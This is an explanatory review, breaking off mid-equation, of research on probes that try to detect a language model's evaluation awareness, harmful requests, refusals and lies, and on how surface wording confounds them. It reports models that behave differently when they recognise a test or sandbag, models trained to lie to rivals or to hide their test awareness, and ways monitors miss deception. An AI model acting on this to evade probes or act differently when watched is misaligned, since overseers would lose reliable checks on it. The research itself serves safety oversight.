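Safety evaluators test a model to learn how it will behave in ordinary use, but a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it. It might behave well only during tests, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model often remarked that it was being tested, which would have made the results unreliable.

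A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. The newer model spontaneously mentioned being tested less often (2.3%, down from 11.0%) but identified tests more often when asked afterwards (45.5%, up from 12.5%). However, the question itself suggests a test. Probes avoid this problem because they need only the model's activations.

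### The usual probe

Researchers usually train evaluation-awareness probes to separate benchmark questions from messages that people sent to a chatbot. The questions come from benchmarks such as MMLU (academic subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics), and the messages come from public collections such as ShareGPT and WildChat. Researchers also use this contrast to test probes trained in other ways.

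Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using several datasets, one of which contrasted textbook reasoning questions with ShareGPT requests. Their preferred probe was built from direct questions about whether the model was being tested, using the difference between the model's activations on the two answers. It separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They conclude that the probe detects more than spurious correlations, but each baseline covers only one cue, and a benchmark layout combines many. The probe also misclassified some real requests that looked like benchmark questions, such as one to find the three least common values in a list.

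Heidari and colleagues built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they suggest a real user or an evaluator. In all six models, the probe's best layer separated questions in an honesty benchmark from WildChat messages with an AUROC above 0.7. They argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate the probe, because the paired prompts have the same style and content. However, the benchmark questions and WildChat messages used to score the probe were not matched in this way. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that surface form largely predicts which texts are tests in such comparisons, and that even a direction built to carry no information about evaluation recovered much of each published score.

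### Crossing context with layout

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a crossed design, with all four combinations of context and layout:

| | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark layout** | Questions from MMLU, GSM8K and ARC (school science) | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark items |
| **Casual layout** | Opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogue | ShareGPT requests |

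The usual probe's training data come only from the top-left and bottom-right cells, where the context can always be predicted from the layout. Testing the probe on the other two cells shows whether it detects the context or the layout.

Length could also reveal the context, because the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the ShareGPT requests 113. Devbunova removed this difference by histogram matching. She divided the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length, each with about the same number of questions. For each bin, she then drew an equal number of ShareGPT requests in the same length range. This gave two groups of 1,076 texts each, with nearly the same lengths.

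A language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote the requests as benchmark items and sometimes included an answer. Real benchmark questions come without answers, so the leaked answers made the rewritten items look less like tests. When Devbunova removed the leakage, the share of rewritten items that the usual probe classified as tests rose from 55–70% to 94–95%.

The table gives the share of each cell that the probes called tests, using one layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

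| Trained on | Benchmark questions | Rewritten requests | MuTual lines | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells (the usual probe) | 98.8% | 94.5% | 0% | 0% |
| All four cells | 98.5% | 7.2% | 100% | 0% |

The usual probe misclassified almost everything in both new cells. When DeepSeek rewrote the requests to sound academic but kept them free-form, the probe classified almost none of them as tests, so it was not responding to formal language.

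### Why the probe followed the layout

Suppose the activations on a text are an average $m$, plus or minus a vector $u$ for context, plus or minus a vector $v$ for layout. A benchmark question has activations $m + u + v$, and an ordinary request has $m - u - v$. The simplest probe uses the difference between the two, $2(u + v)$, as its direction. A rewritten request has activations $m - u + v$, so its score, measured from the midpoint $m$, is

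$$2(u+v)\cdot(v-u) = 2\left(\lVert v\rVert^2 - \lVert u\rVert^2\right)$$

Whenever layout changes the activations more than context does, the score is positive and the probe classifies the request as a test. This can happen even if the model represents context well. The formula is only approximate for Devbunova's probes, which used logistic regression.

The same test works for any two cues. An experiment on a small Qwen model used it to compare 37 text features in pairs. For example, a classifier trained to separate Spanish code from English prose then sorted Spanish prose and English code by language, not by whether the text was code. Probes usually learned the feature that changed the average activations more, as the formula predicts. Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features, so a probe for either is especially likely to learn something else that varies with it in the training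 data.

If the four cells differ only in context and layout, training on all of them should solve the problem. The average of the two test cells minus the average of the two ordinary cells is then $2u$, because the layout terms cancel.

### Did the repaired probe learn the datasets?

Devbunova's ordinary requests, rewritten or not, all came from ShareGPT, and every test item came from another dataset. A probe could therefore get all four cells right by recognizing ShareGPT requests, without detecting tests. Devbunova scored the repaired probe on a random fifth of the same data, so the probe had already trained on texts from every source.

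The repaired probe's 100% for MuTual is particularly doubtful. MuTual supplied all the casual test items, which were shorter than the other texts because the length matching covered only the two cells that the usual probe trains on. Devbunova kept only the first line of each dialogue, without the rest of the task, and calls the result an approximation. Someone reading such a line would have little reason to suspect a test. If the model has no reason to either, the usual probe's 0% is closer to the right answer than 100%.

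*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) ran Devbunova's texts through Gemma 3 1B and found an SAE feature with an average strength of 23.1 on tests and 15.9 on ordinary use. The difference comes entirely from one source of tests, MuTual, where the average was 44.6, compared with 1.6 on the benchmark questions. The feature was even stronger, at 46.6, on ordinary requests in an academic tone, so "test" would be a poor label for it.

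Devbunova also tried the repaired probe on 920 free-form test prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks that check whether models refuse harmful requests. Neither benchmark was in the probe's training data. The probe classified none of the prompts as tests. This is evidence against a general test detector, but it isn't decisive, because real users make harmful requests too and it may be impossible to tell from the text which ones come from a benchmark.

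A clearer check would be to train the probe on the other three cells and test it on MuTual. Success would show that it hadn't just memorized MuTual. A second dataset of casual test items, also kept out of training, would show whether the probe generalizes further. Adding dialogue that is not part of any test, such as lines from film scripts, would also help. If the probe classified these lines as tests, it would have learned the style of dialogue. The ordinary requests also need a second source, such as WildChat, so that "not from ShareGPT" no longer identifies a test.

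A probe's accuracy can vary widely across datasets it wasn't trained on. *Latent Undertow* (2026), which studies how typos affect probes, trained probes on 28 datasets and tested them on a 29th, holding out each dataset in turn. The standard deviation of accuracy across the held-out datasets was 0.25 to 0.30, compared with about 0.01 when the training and test texts came from the same datasets. A single score from a random split would have hidden nearly all of this variation.

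### What if the model goes by layout too?

Devbunova's labels indicate where a text came from, not whether the model takes it for a test. A request rewritten as a multiple-choice question looks like a test to almost anyone, so a probe that correctly detects what the model takes for a test should classify the request as one, regardless of its source.

Nayan and colleagues found some evidence for this when they showed Devbunova's texts to open models and asked whether each was a test. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Devbunova probed, recognized over 90% of the benchmark questions as tests but almost none of the rewritten requests as ordinary use. So the usual probe may have correctly detected the model's judgment and been wrong only about where the texts came from. Layout is a confound if the label means "this is a test", but if it means "the model thinks this is a test", layout could be part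 of how the model decides.

To check the second meaning, researchers need to know whether the model took each text for a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and to avoid mentioning tests in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions, but in only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench prompts and 14.8% of answers to WildChat messages. So this model, too, seems to rely on whether a text looks like a test question.

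The model also responded to being told whether it was being evaluated. When Donnelly and colleagues told it that it was, the rate on HarmBench rose to 94.3%, and when they told it that it was not, the rate on MMLU fell to 0.1%. The training may have strengthened the model's reliance on layout, because it included the sign in benchmark answers but not in WildChat answers, a split much like the one in the usual probe's training data. But the original model already mentioned test questions in its reasoning on 34.5% of MMLU prompts and 0.5% of HarmBench prompts.

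Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether ten probes could predict the sign from activations just before the model began reasoning. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets. Another, built with Heidari and colleagues' method, scored 0.931 on a set of reasoning puzzles but between 0.44 and 0.50 on the other three. All the puzzle prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects awareness of a test. The weak results on the other datasets don't rule out a readable signal, because the researchers built the probes on the original model and the extra training may have changed its activations.

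Realistic layout may not be enough to make a test convincing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses real coding tasks from the institute's work to distinguish awareness caused by the task from awareness caused by the environment. It points out that awareness caused by the task may be unavoidable, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in practice.

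### Is evaluation awareness one ability?

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across up to 37 models. The measures included how well a model identified tests when asked, how well a probe identified them, and how much a model's response to harmful requests changed with their framing. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures correlated significantly. Models that were better at identifying tests were less affected by the framing, with a rank correlation of −0.79. They conclude that evaluation awareness consists of at least three weakly related abilities.

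This may be right, but weak correlations can also come from noisy measures. On Devbunova's texts, for example, the best model had an AUROC of only 0.622, so much of the variation between models could be due to chance.

Nayan and colleagues also argue that a model's internal signal persists when the format changes. A probe on Gemma 2 9B kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten prompts, even though some rewrites pushed the accuracy of the model's own answers below 50%. But the rewrites they report for this probe only add a fixed instruction before or after each prompt, so the original text remains, along with any surface cues it contained.

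Probe scores can also disagree with what a model says unprompted. Heidari and colleagues gave each of their six models 1,000 questions from the honesty benchmark and had another language model rate the responses for signs of awareness. For every model, at least 93.9% of the responses contained none. The rank correlation between these ratings and the probe's scores never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and for most models it was no higher than a random direction could achieve. However, when only about 6% of responses show any awareness, even a probe that ranked all of them above the rest would have a correlation of only about 0.4, so the low correlations are weaker evidence of disagreement than they first appear.

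Asking a model directly whether a transcript is a test can also produce confounded answers. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, and the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In a crossed design, six models then each judged ordinary transcripts written by all six. The model that wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like. Having the judge rewrite the last few messages did not remove the effect, so Li and colleagues recommend using ordinary transcripts from the same family of models as the judge.

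## Do harmfulness and refusal labels track meaning or wording?

A feature or probe labeled "refusal" may respond to harmful requests, to the model's decision to refuse, or to alarming words. These usually occur together, but not always. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, asked models for four synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered this harmless request, and Gemma-3-12B refused it.

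| Request | Harmful? | Alarming words? | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a bomb | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Which home printer makes passable banknotes | Yes | Hardly | Depends on the model |
| Synonyms to "murder" in an essay | No | Yes | Depends on the model |
| The phone number of a person who doesn't exist | No | No | It should |
| Three tips for staying healthy | No | No | No |

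Researchers often look for a harmfulness or refusal direction by contrasting harmful requests, such as those in AdvBench, with general instructions, such as those in Alpaca. This contrast uses only requests like those in the first and last rows, where all three properties agree. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* that when refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones form separate clusters, the clusters could reflect harmfulness, refusal or both. The sets also differ in topic and phrasing, because different people wrote them for different purposes.

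### Near-perfect probes on new datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using the last layer's activations on the last token. Each probe learned to separate one harmful dataset from one harmless one. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out requests from the same two datasets.

They then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three datasets that the probes had not seen:

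| Test data | What it contains | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out requests from the training datasets | Both kinds | 98.8–100% |
| Dolly | Harmless requests | 79–95% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0–31% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 0.4–43% |

Each new dataset contains only harmful or only harmless requests, so 0% on HarmBench means the probe classified every harmful request as harmless. Phrasing may be part of the reason. The two harmful training sets are mostly questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench are mostly instructions, so a probe that had partly learned to detect questions would make this mistake.

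However, these accuracies depend on the threshold. If a probe's scores are all lower on a new dataset, it can miss every harmful request even though it still ranks them above the harmless ones. An AUROC would have measured how well the probe ranked the requests.

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only the frequency of words and short phrases in each request. On the familiar datasets, their accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes, too, may rely on surface patterns.

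The tie between the probe and the word counter shows that vocabulary is enough to separate these datasets, so a high score on them cannot show that a probe detects anything more. It also does not show that the probe uses vocabulary. If every harmful request in a dataset were in capital letters, a classifier that detected capitals and a careful reader who judged only the content would both get perfect scores. And when the word counter already scores above 95%, a better method can't score much higher. It would be more informative to check whether the probe and the word counter make the same mistakes, or to test both on harmful requests that use harmless-sounding words and harmless requests that use harmful-sounding ones.

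### Harmless requests in a harmful form

For the probes, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless, keeping the grammar and length the same. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread".

These rewrites are supposed to be harmless, so accuracy on them is the share that the probe classified as harmless, whereas accuracy on the original requests is the share it classified as harmful. Accuracy on the rewrites was 8% to 37%, so the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them as harmful.

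This is much stronger evidence than the tie with word counts, because the probes still flagged most of the requests after the harmful content was removed. The content still made some difference. On AdvBench, for example, one Gemma probe flagged 99% of the original requests and about 76% of the rewrites. The rewrites were also unusual, because GPT-4o was instructed to use replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, with "launder money" to "lauder clothes" given as an example. The probes' training data contained no harmless requests in this form, so training didn't penalize a probe for relying on the form.

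When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, which suggests that their phrasing had caused most of the false alarms. But Wang and colleagues paraphrased only harmless requests. If GPT-4o's paraphrases resemble ordinary instructions, the probe might classify paraphrased harmful requests as harmless too. Accuracy would then have risen only because the probe's default answer had switched from harmful to harmless. Paraphrasing the original harmful requests as well would have tested this.

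They also found that three models, when asked directly, classified requests from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench with 96.5% to 100% accuracy. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use this understanding. This may be true, but a model could also do well on these datasets by reacting to alarming words. Asking the models about the harmless rewrites would have been a fairer comparison.

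### Why a low false-alarm rate is not enough

XSTest uses 450 prompts to test whether models refuse too much. Of these, 250 are safe, though many contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?". The other 200 are unsafe and use the same words, such as "How can I kill a person?". Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts, which suggests that the probes respond to the alarming words.

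A probe that flags few of the safe prompts has not necessarily learned to recognize harm, though. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca requests and set each threshold to catch about 95% of a separate sample of AdvBench requests. He then tested them on pairs of requests about the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate, such as spreading a malicious program and analyzing it after an attack. The table compares probes on five models with two classifiers that see only words or short sequences of letters, using the main set of 70 pairs:

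| | Activation probes | Text classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, AdvBench against XSTest's safe prompts | 0.996–0.999 | 0.976–0.987 |
| AUROC, same-topic pairs | 0.70–0.86 | 0.54–0.57 |
| Pairs in which the harmful request scored higher | 83–93% | 59–70% |
| Harmful requests flagged, same-topic pairs | 94–100% | 73–79% |
| Harmless requests flagged, same-topic pairs | 69–99% | 66–80% |
| Safe XSTest prompts flagged | 0–1.2% | 0.8–4.8% |

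The text classifiers flagged less than 5% of XSTest's safe prompts but barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic. A low false-alarm rate on XSTest is therefore weak evidence that a classifier detects harm. The rate may be low just because XSTest's short questions don't much resemble AdvBench's instructions.

The activation probes detected something the text classifiers had not learned. The probes usually ranked the harmful request in a pair above its harmless counterpart, but they still flagged most of the harmless ones. This can happen when the topic affects the score more than the harm does. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 9 and its harmless counterpart scores 7, while a harmful request about medicine scores 5 and its harmless counterpart scores 3. The harmful request scores higher in each pair, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful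 medical request also flags the harmless request about malware.

Three alternative classifiers on the same activations did not solve the problem. They flagged only 0–21% of the harmless requests in the pairs, but they caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones.

The pairs also didn't remove every clue in the wording. A word-based classifier that Schwarz trained on some of the pairs had an AUROC of 0.955 on others. Legitimate requests may use words such as "analyze" or "prevent" more often. An automated judge also found that only 72% of the study's 450 pairs made their requests in the same way. The probes' advantage over the text classifiers could therefore come partly from recognizing a wider range of words with similar meanings.

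### Keeping words from giving the answer away

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tried to remove such clues from their dataset. They found that the words alone reveal the label in many public safety datasets, where probes come close to their best possible score with as few as 32 training examples. For their own dataset, they had Claude rewrite harmful requests from 31 public collections and write a harmless twin for each. In one pair, the harmful request is about a printer for making passable "twenty pound" notes, and the twin changes "twenty pound" to "stage money". They also tracked words that kept appearing only in harmful requests or only in harmless ones, and had later pairs use those words in the opposite kind of request.

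Tracking words across pairs matters because matching within each pair is not enough. If every harmless twin contained the word "stage", a probe could learn to detect that word instead of harmfulness. Balancing words across pairs makes each word alone less informative, although combinations of words can still predict the label.

Probes on larger Qwen models made fewer errors on this dataset and five others built from similar pairs, even with a million training examples. Small models can also detect individual words, so the improvement with model size is some evidence that the probes use more than that.

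Another option is to train the probe on prompts with matched wording. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on both halves of XSTest, so alarming words appeared in both safe and unsafe prompts. He divided the prompts into eight groups, each containing one or two types of safe prompt and the unsafe prompts written to match them, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training. The probes' AUROC was 0.88 to 0.93 on four models, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier.

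These were base models, which had not yet been trained to act as chat assistants, so a learned decision to refuse is unlikely to explain the probes' success.

Much of the advantage disappeared when Tsatsos tested the same probes on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, they flagged 59–81% of the toxic prompts, but also 29–42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so these false positives would not have shown up if those instructions had been the only harmless prompts tested.

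Tsatsos also found that a threshold catching 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. So Wang and colleagues' very low accuracies on new datasets may partly reflect a shift in the scores, although the lower AUROCs in Tsatsos's results show that the ranking also got worse.

### Are harmfulness and refusal separate?

Pairing harmful and harmless requests with similar wording helps to separate harm from alarming words, but not from refusal, because chat models usually refuse the harmful request in each pair. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at harmful requests that a model mistakenly answers and harmless ones that it mistakenly refuses. Together with the usual cases, these give all four combinations of harm and refusal, as in a crossed design.

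At the last token of the user's request, the model's activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At a slightly later position, after the fixed tokens that chat models place between a request and the reply, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

They then tested whether the two directions affect the model differently. They added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless requests and told the model to answer "No" or "Certainly". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

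The first result is more informative. If the harmfulness direction merely caused refusals, it should have made "No" more likely, but it made "No" less likely. The second result is ambiguous because "No" both says the request is harmless and resembles a refusal. In a reply to a reader, Zhao and colleagues say that the refusal direction may be shallow, directly eliciting words of refusal. It could therefore have kept the answer at "No" however the model judged the request.

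Mishra and colleagues tested the separation on 15 models by looking at requests on which models disagree. Take two models, A and B, and only the requests that exactly one of them refuses. Let $\pi_A$ be the AUROC with which A's harmfulness score predicts A's refusals, and $\pi_B$ the same for B. They calculate

$$\Pi = \pi_A + \pi_B - 1$$

If both scores depend only on the text, and do so in the same way, a request that scores high for A also scores high for B. Only one of the models refuses it, so the better the scores predict A's refusals, the worse they predict B's. So $\pi_B = 1 - \pi_A$, and $\Pi$ is zero. If each score follows its own model's decision, $\Pi$ is positive.

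For scores computed with Zhao and colleagues' method, $\Pi$ was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. For comparison, $\Pi$ was 0.45 for the probability that the model's reply would begin with a typical refusal word. This supports the claim that the earlier position mostly carries information about the request, and the later one about the model's decision.

The "murder" request fits this pattern. The false alarm came only from the score at the end of the request for Llama, which answered it, and only from the score just before the reply for Gemma, which refused it.

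### Is the harmfulness score about more than the text?

A score can be independent of refusal and still follow the wording. To find out, Mishra and colleagues collected 2,248 requests reworded so that harmful ones looked harmless or harmless ones looked harmful. On familiar requests, the activation-based scores had an AUROC of at least 0.998, and a word-based classifier had 0.96 to 0.98. The table gives the results on the reworded requests, with activations from the end of the request and 2,000 training examples of each kind:

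| Method | What it sees | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' method | Activations | 0.65 |
| Word-based classifier | Text | 0.75 |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | Text | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | Activations | 0.81 |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | Text | 0.81 |
| Small neural network probe | Activations | 0.81 |

Zhao and colleagues' method, which compares a request's activations with the average activations of harmful and harmless requests, did worse than the word-based classifier. The probes did better than that classifier and about as well as the classifiers trained on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate, smaller model computes from a text. Embeddings capture some of a text's meaning, so this tie doesn't show that the probes only count words, but it does mean that their success on these requests isn't evidence that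 the larger model understands harm more deeply.

The probes had a clearer advantage on harmful requests that came with a legitimate-sounding justification. On these requests, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the linear embedding classifier's, and the probe scored higher in all 15 models. This advantage appeared only with the largest training set.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Models should also refuse some harmless requests, such as questions about people who don't exist. If a refusal direction found using harmful requests also appears for these requests, it cannot represent only harm or alarming words.

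Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four prompts that share a topic and a form. A set might ask how to find a phone number, for instance, with only the target changing:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | The target is fictional or unsupported | A small edit makes the question answerable |
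| **Safety** | The target is real and sensitive | A small edit makes the request harmless |

For each kind of refusal, they computed a direction by averaging the difference between activations just before the reply on the refused prompts and on the answered ones. Anything the edit left unchanged, such as the template, largely cancels out. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models, at the layer where they were most similar.

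Son and colleagues also tested whether the template explained the similarity between the two kinds of refused prompt. If it did, the answered prompts, which share the template, should be at least as similar to each other. They were more similar at every layer, so the template gives no particular reason for the refused prompts to resemble each other. The edits could still share something besides refusal, such as replacing an ordinary target with an unusual one.

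They also report that 92–95% of the length of each direction lies along a common direction, which they define as the one halfway between the two. This share adds no evidence beyond the cosine similarity $c$, because it always equals $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$. Even two perpendicular directions would have a share of 71%.

Probes trained on one kind of refusal and tested on the other provide separate evidence:

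| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowledge | 95–96% |
| Safety | Safety | 82–86% |
| Safety | Knowledge | 81–86% |
| Knowledge | Safety | 58–63% |

The probe trained on safety refusals worked almost as well on knowledge refusals, which involve no harmful request. This supports a label such as "refusal" over "harm" at this position. The probe trained on knowledge refusals was the most accurate on its own data but did little better than chance on safety refusals. It may detect fictional names or unanswerable questions, so "refusal" would be a poor label for it.

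Son and colleagues kept only sets of four prompts in which all six models refused the two they should refuse and answered the other two, so the prompts were unusually clear-cut. The results may not hold for borderline requests, where a monitor is most likely to make mistakes.

### When the model itself reacts to words

An alarming word may itself cause a model to refuse, so it is not necessarily a confound for a label that means "the model will refuse". Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, showed that training can create such a link. They trained a Llama base model on ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, each containing one of five keywords. The responses to the harmful requests explained the danger without an opening such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot help". In five further versions of the training data, they added such an opening only to the roughly 51 responses to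 requests with one keyword.

They then gave each model 50 harmless requests per keyword and counted how many it answered:

| Keyword in the request | No openings added | Openings added for this keyword | Openings added for another keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

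For every keyword, the model trained with openings for that keyword answered the fewest requests. If the choice of keyword made no difference, all five models would match their keywords only about once in 120 times. The individual effects are less certain, since six percentage points is only three requests. Most of the drop for "money" was not specific to that word, since it occurred whichever keyword had the openings.

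Kim and Kim measured the models' replies, not their activations. But a probe that correctly predicted refusals in the "shoot" model would have to respond more often to harmless requests containing "shoot", which would be an error in a probe for harmful requests.

Checking a probe for refusals therefore requires the model's actual replies, and wording can distort the refusal labels too. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In an audit of 135 replies that this rule had counted as answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases.

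## What do deception and lie probes detect?

A falsehood is a statement that is not true. A lie, in the definition most of this research uses, is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Deception is broader and includes misleading people by leaving out what matters. The three often occur together, but not always:

| Example | False? | Believed false? | Misleading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model misremembers a date | Yes | No | By accident |
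| A model tells a curator that a fake vase is genuine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model describes a museum's collection but leaves out that a vase is fake | No | No | Yes |
| A model plays a game in which only wrong answers count | Yes | Yes | No |

The game counts as lying under the simple definition, although few people would call it that. It is also hard to establish what a language model believes. Researchers usually treat an answer as the model's belief if the model gives that answer consistently when it has no incentive to lie.

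### What comes with an instructed lie

Models rarely lie spontaneously in experiments, so researchers usually tell them to. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a widely used deception probe that relies on such instructions but does not need any lies. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how it works:

1. Write two system prompts, which are instructions that a model receives before a conversation. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive person.
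2. After each prompt, insert the same statement as the model's reply, such as a sentence about blue whales.
3. Save the activations on the statement, leaving out the last five tokens so that the text does not yet show whether the statement is true.
4. Train a probe to tell which system prompt came first.

The replies are identical, so the probe cannot use their wording. But a reply is labeled "deceptive" only because an instruction to be deceptive came before it. The probe still did well on other kinds of deception, with an AUROC above 0.96 in scenarios such as concealing insider trading.

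Other datasets use one prompt, such as "Please state a fact", followed by either a true or a false statement. The shared prompt doesn't reveal the label, but only the true statement complies with the request. The model also usually gives the true statement a higher probability, because developers train models to be honest. Depending on the dataset, a probe for lies could therefore learn to detect an instruction, a failure to comply or an unlikely answer.

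### A probe that ranks the truth backwards

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) demonstrates the compliance problem with a game. The system prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1, and then either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers in a letter code that changes every round, so no letter always stands for the same number.

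Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict the secret number using only conversations with allies. In these conversations, the true number always matches the answer the model should give, so we can't tell from the training data which one the probe has learned. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of $a$ for the true number must have an AUROC of $1 - a$ for the answer the model should give.

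Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to every rival. At the last layer, a truth probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, while one trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The low score alone could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating truth from compliance.

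The probe may also have detected a copy of the number from the system prompt. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the number by comparing two quantities. The probe then scored at chance through layer 16 but 1.000 in deeper layers, which simple copying would not explain. However, no model learned to lie reliably in this version.

Testing the probe on additional honest conversations would not reveal the problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, two probes trained under different system prompts made no errors on one set of conversations with allies, but on the matching conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

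### Both answers under one prompt

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether existing probes have similar problems. They wrote system prompts for 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the Federation in *Star Trek*. Three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, then answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona. This produced 8,916 responses. The researchers kept only questions that every model answered truthfully as the assistant and falsely as the persona.

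They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an assistant, even if the statement fits a persona the model is playing. If the model plays a flat-earther and claims that the Earth is flat, that counts as a lie. They chose this definition because a false statement can harm users whether or not the model is playing a role.

The evaluation covered eight existing methods, one in two versions. When each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, most of the probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But the true answers always followed the assistant prompt and the false ones followed a persona prompt, so a probe could score well by detecting which prompt came before the answer.

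To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the persona prompt. For example, they told the model it was a conspiracy theorist, then inserted either its true or its false answer about the 1969 Moon landing. They also tried putting both answers after the assistant prompt.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. One probe, from *"Did you lie?"* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), uses the model's activations when it answers that question about its previous reply. The other older probes follow methods by Goldowsky-Dill, Zou, Cundy, and Marks and Bürger. "RepE" is the probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions.

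| Probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the assistant prompt | Both under the persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooney | 0.901 | 0.991 | 0.328 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.438 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | 0.941 | 0.893 | 0.819 |
| Zou RepE | 0.921 | 0.602 | 0.824 |
| Marks/Bürger, chat version | 0.899 | 0.976 | 0.885 |
| Cundy | 0.906 | 0.986 | 0.901 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.976 |

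If the Cooney probe had detected only the system prompt, its AUROC would have fallen to 0.5 when both answers had the same prompt. It fell to 0.328 under the persona prompt, so something must have made the probe tend to score true answers as more deceptive than false ones. Under that prompt, the true answer breaks character and is less likely than the false one.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that a probe's honesty score changes by $+t$ for a true answer and $-t$ for a false one, by $+c$ for an answer that suits the prompt and $-c$ for one that does not, and by $+p$ for the assistant prompt and $-p$ for a persona prompt. The average gap between true and false answers is then:

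$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{own prompts:}\quad & 2t + 2p\\
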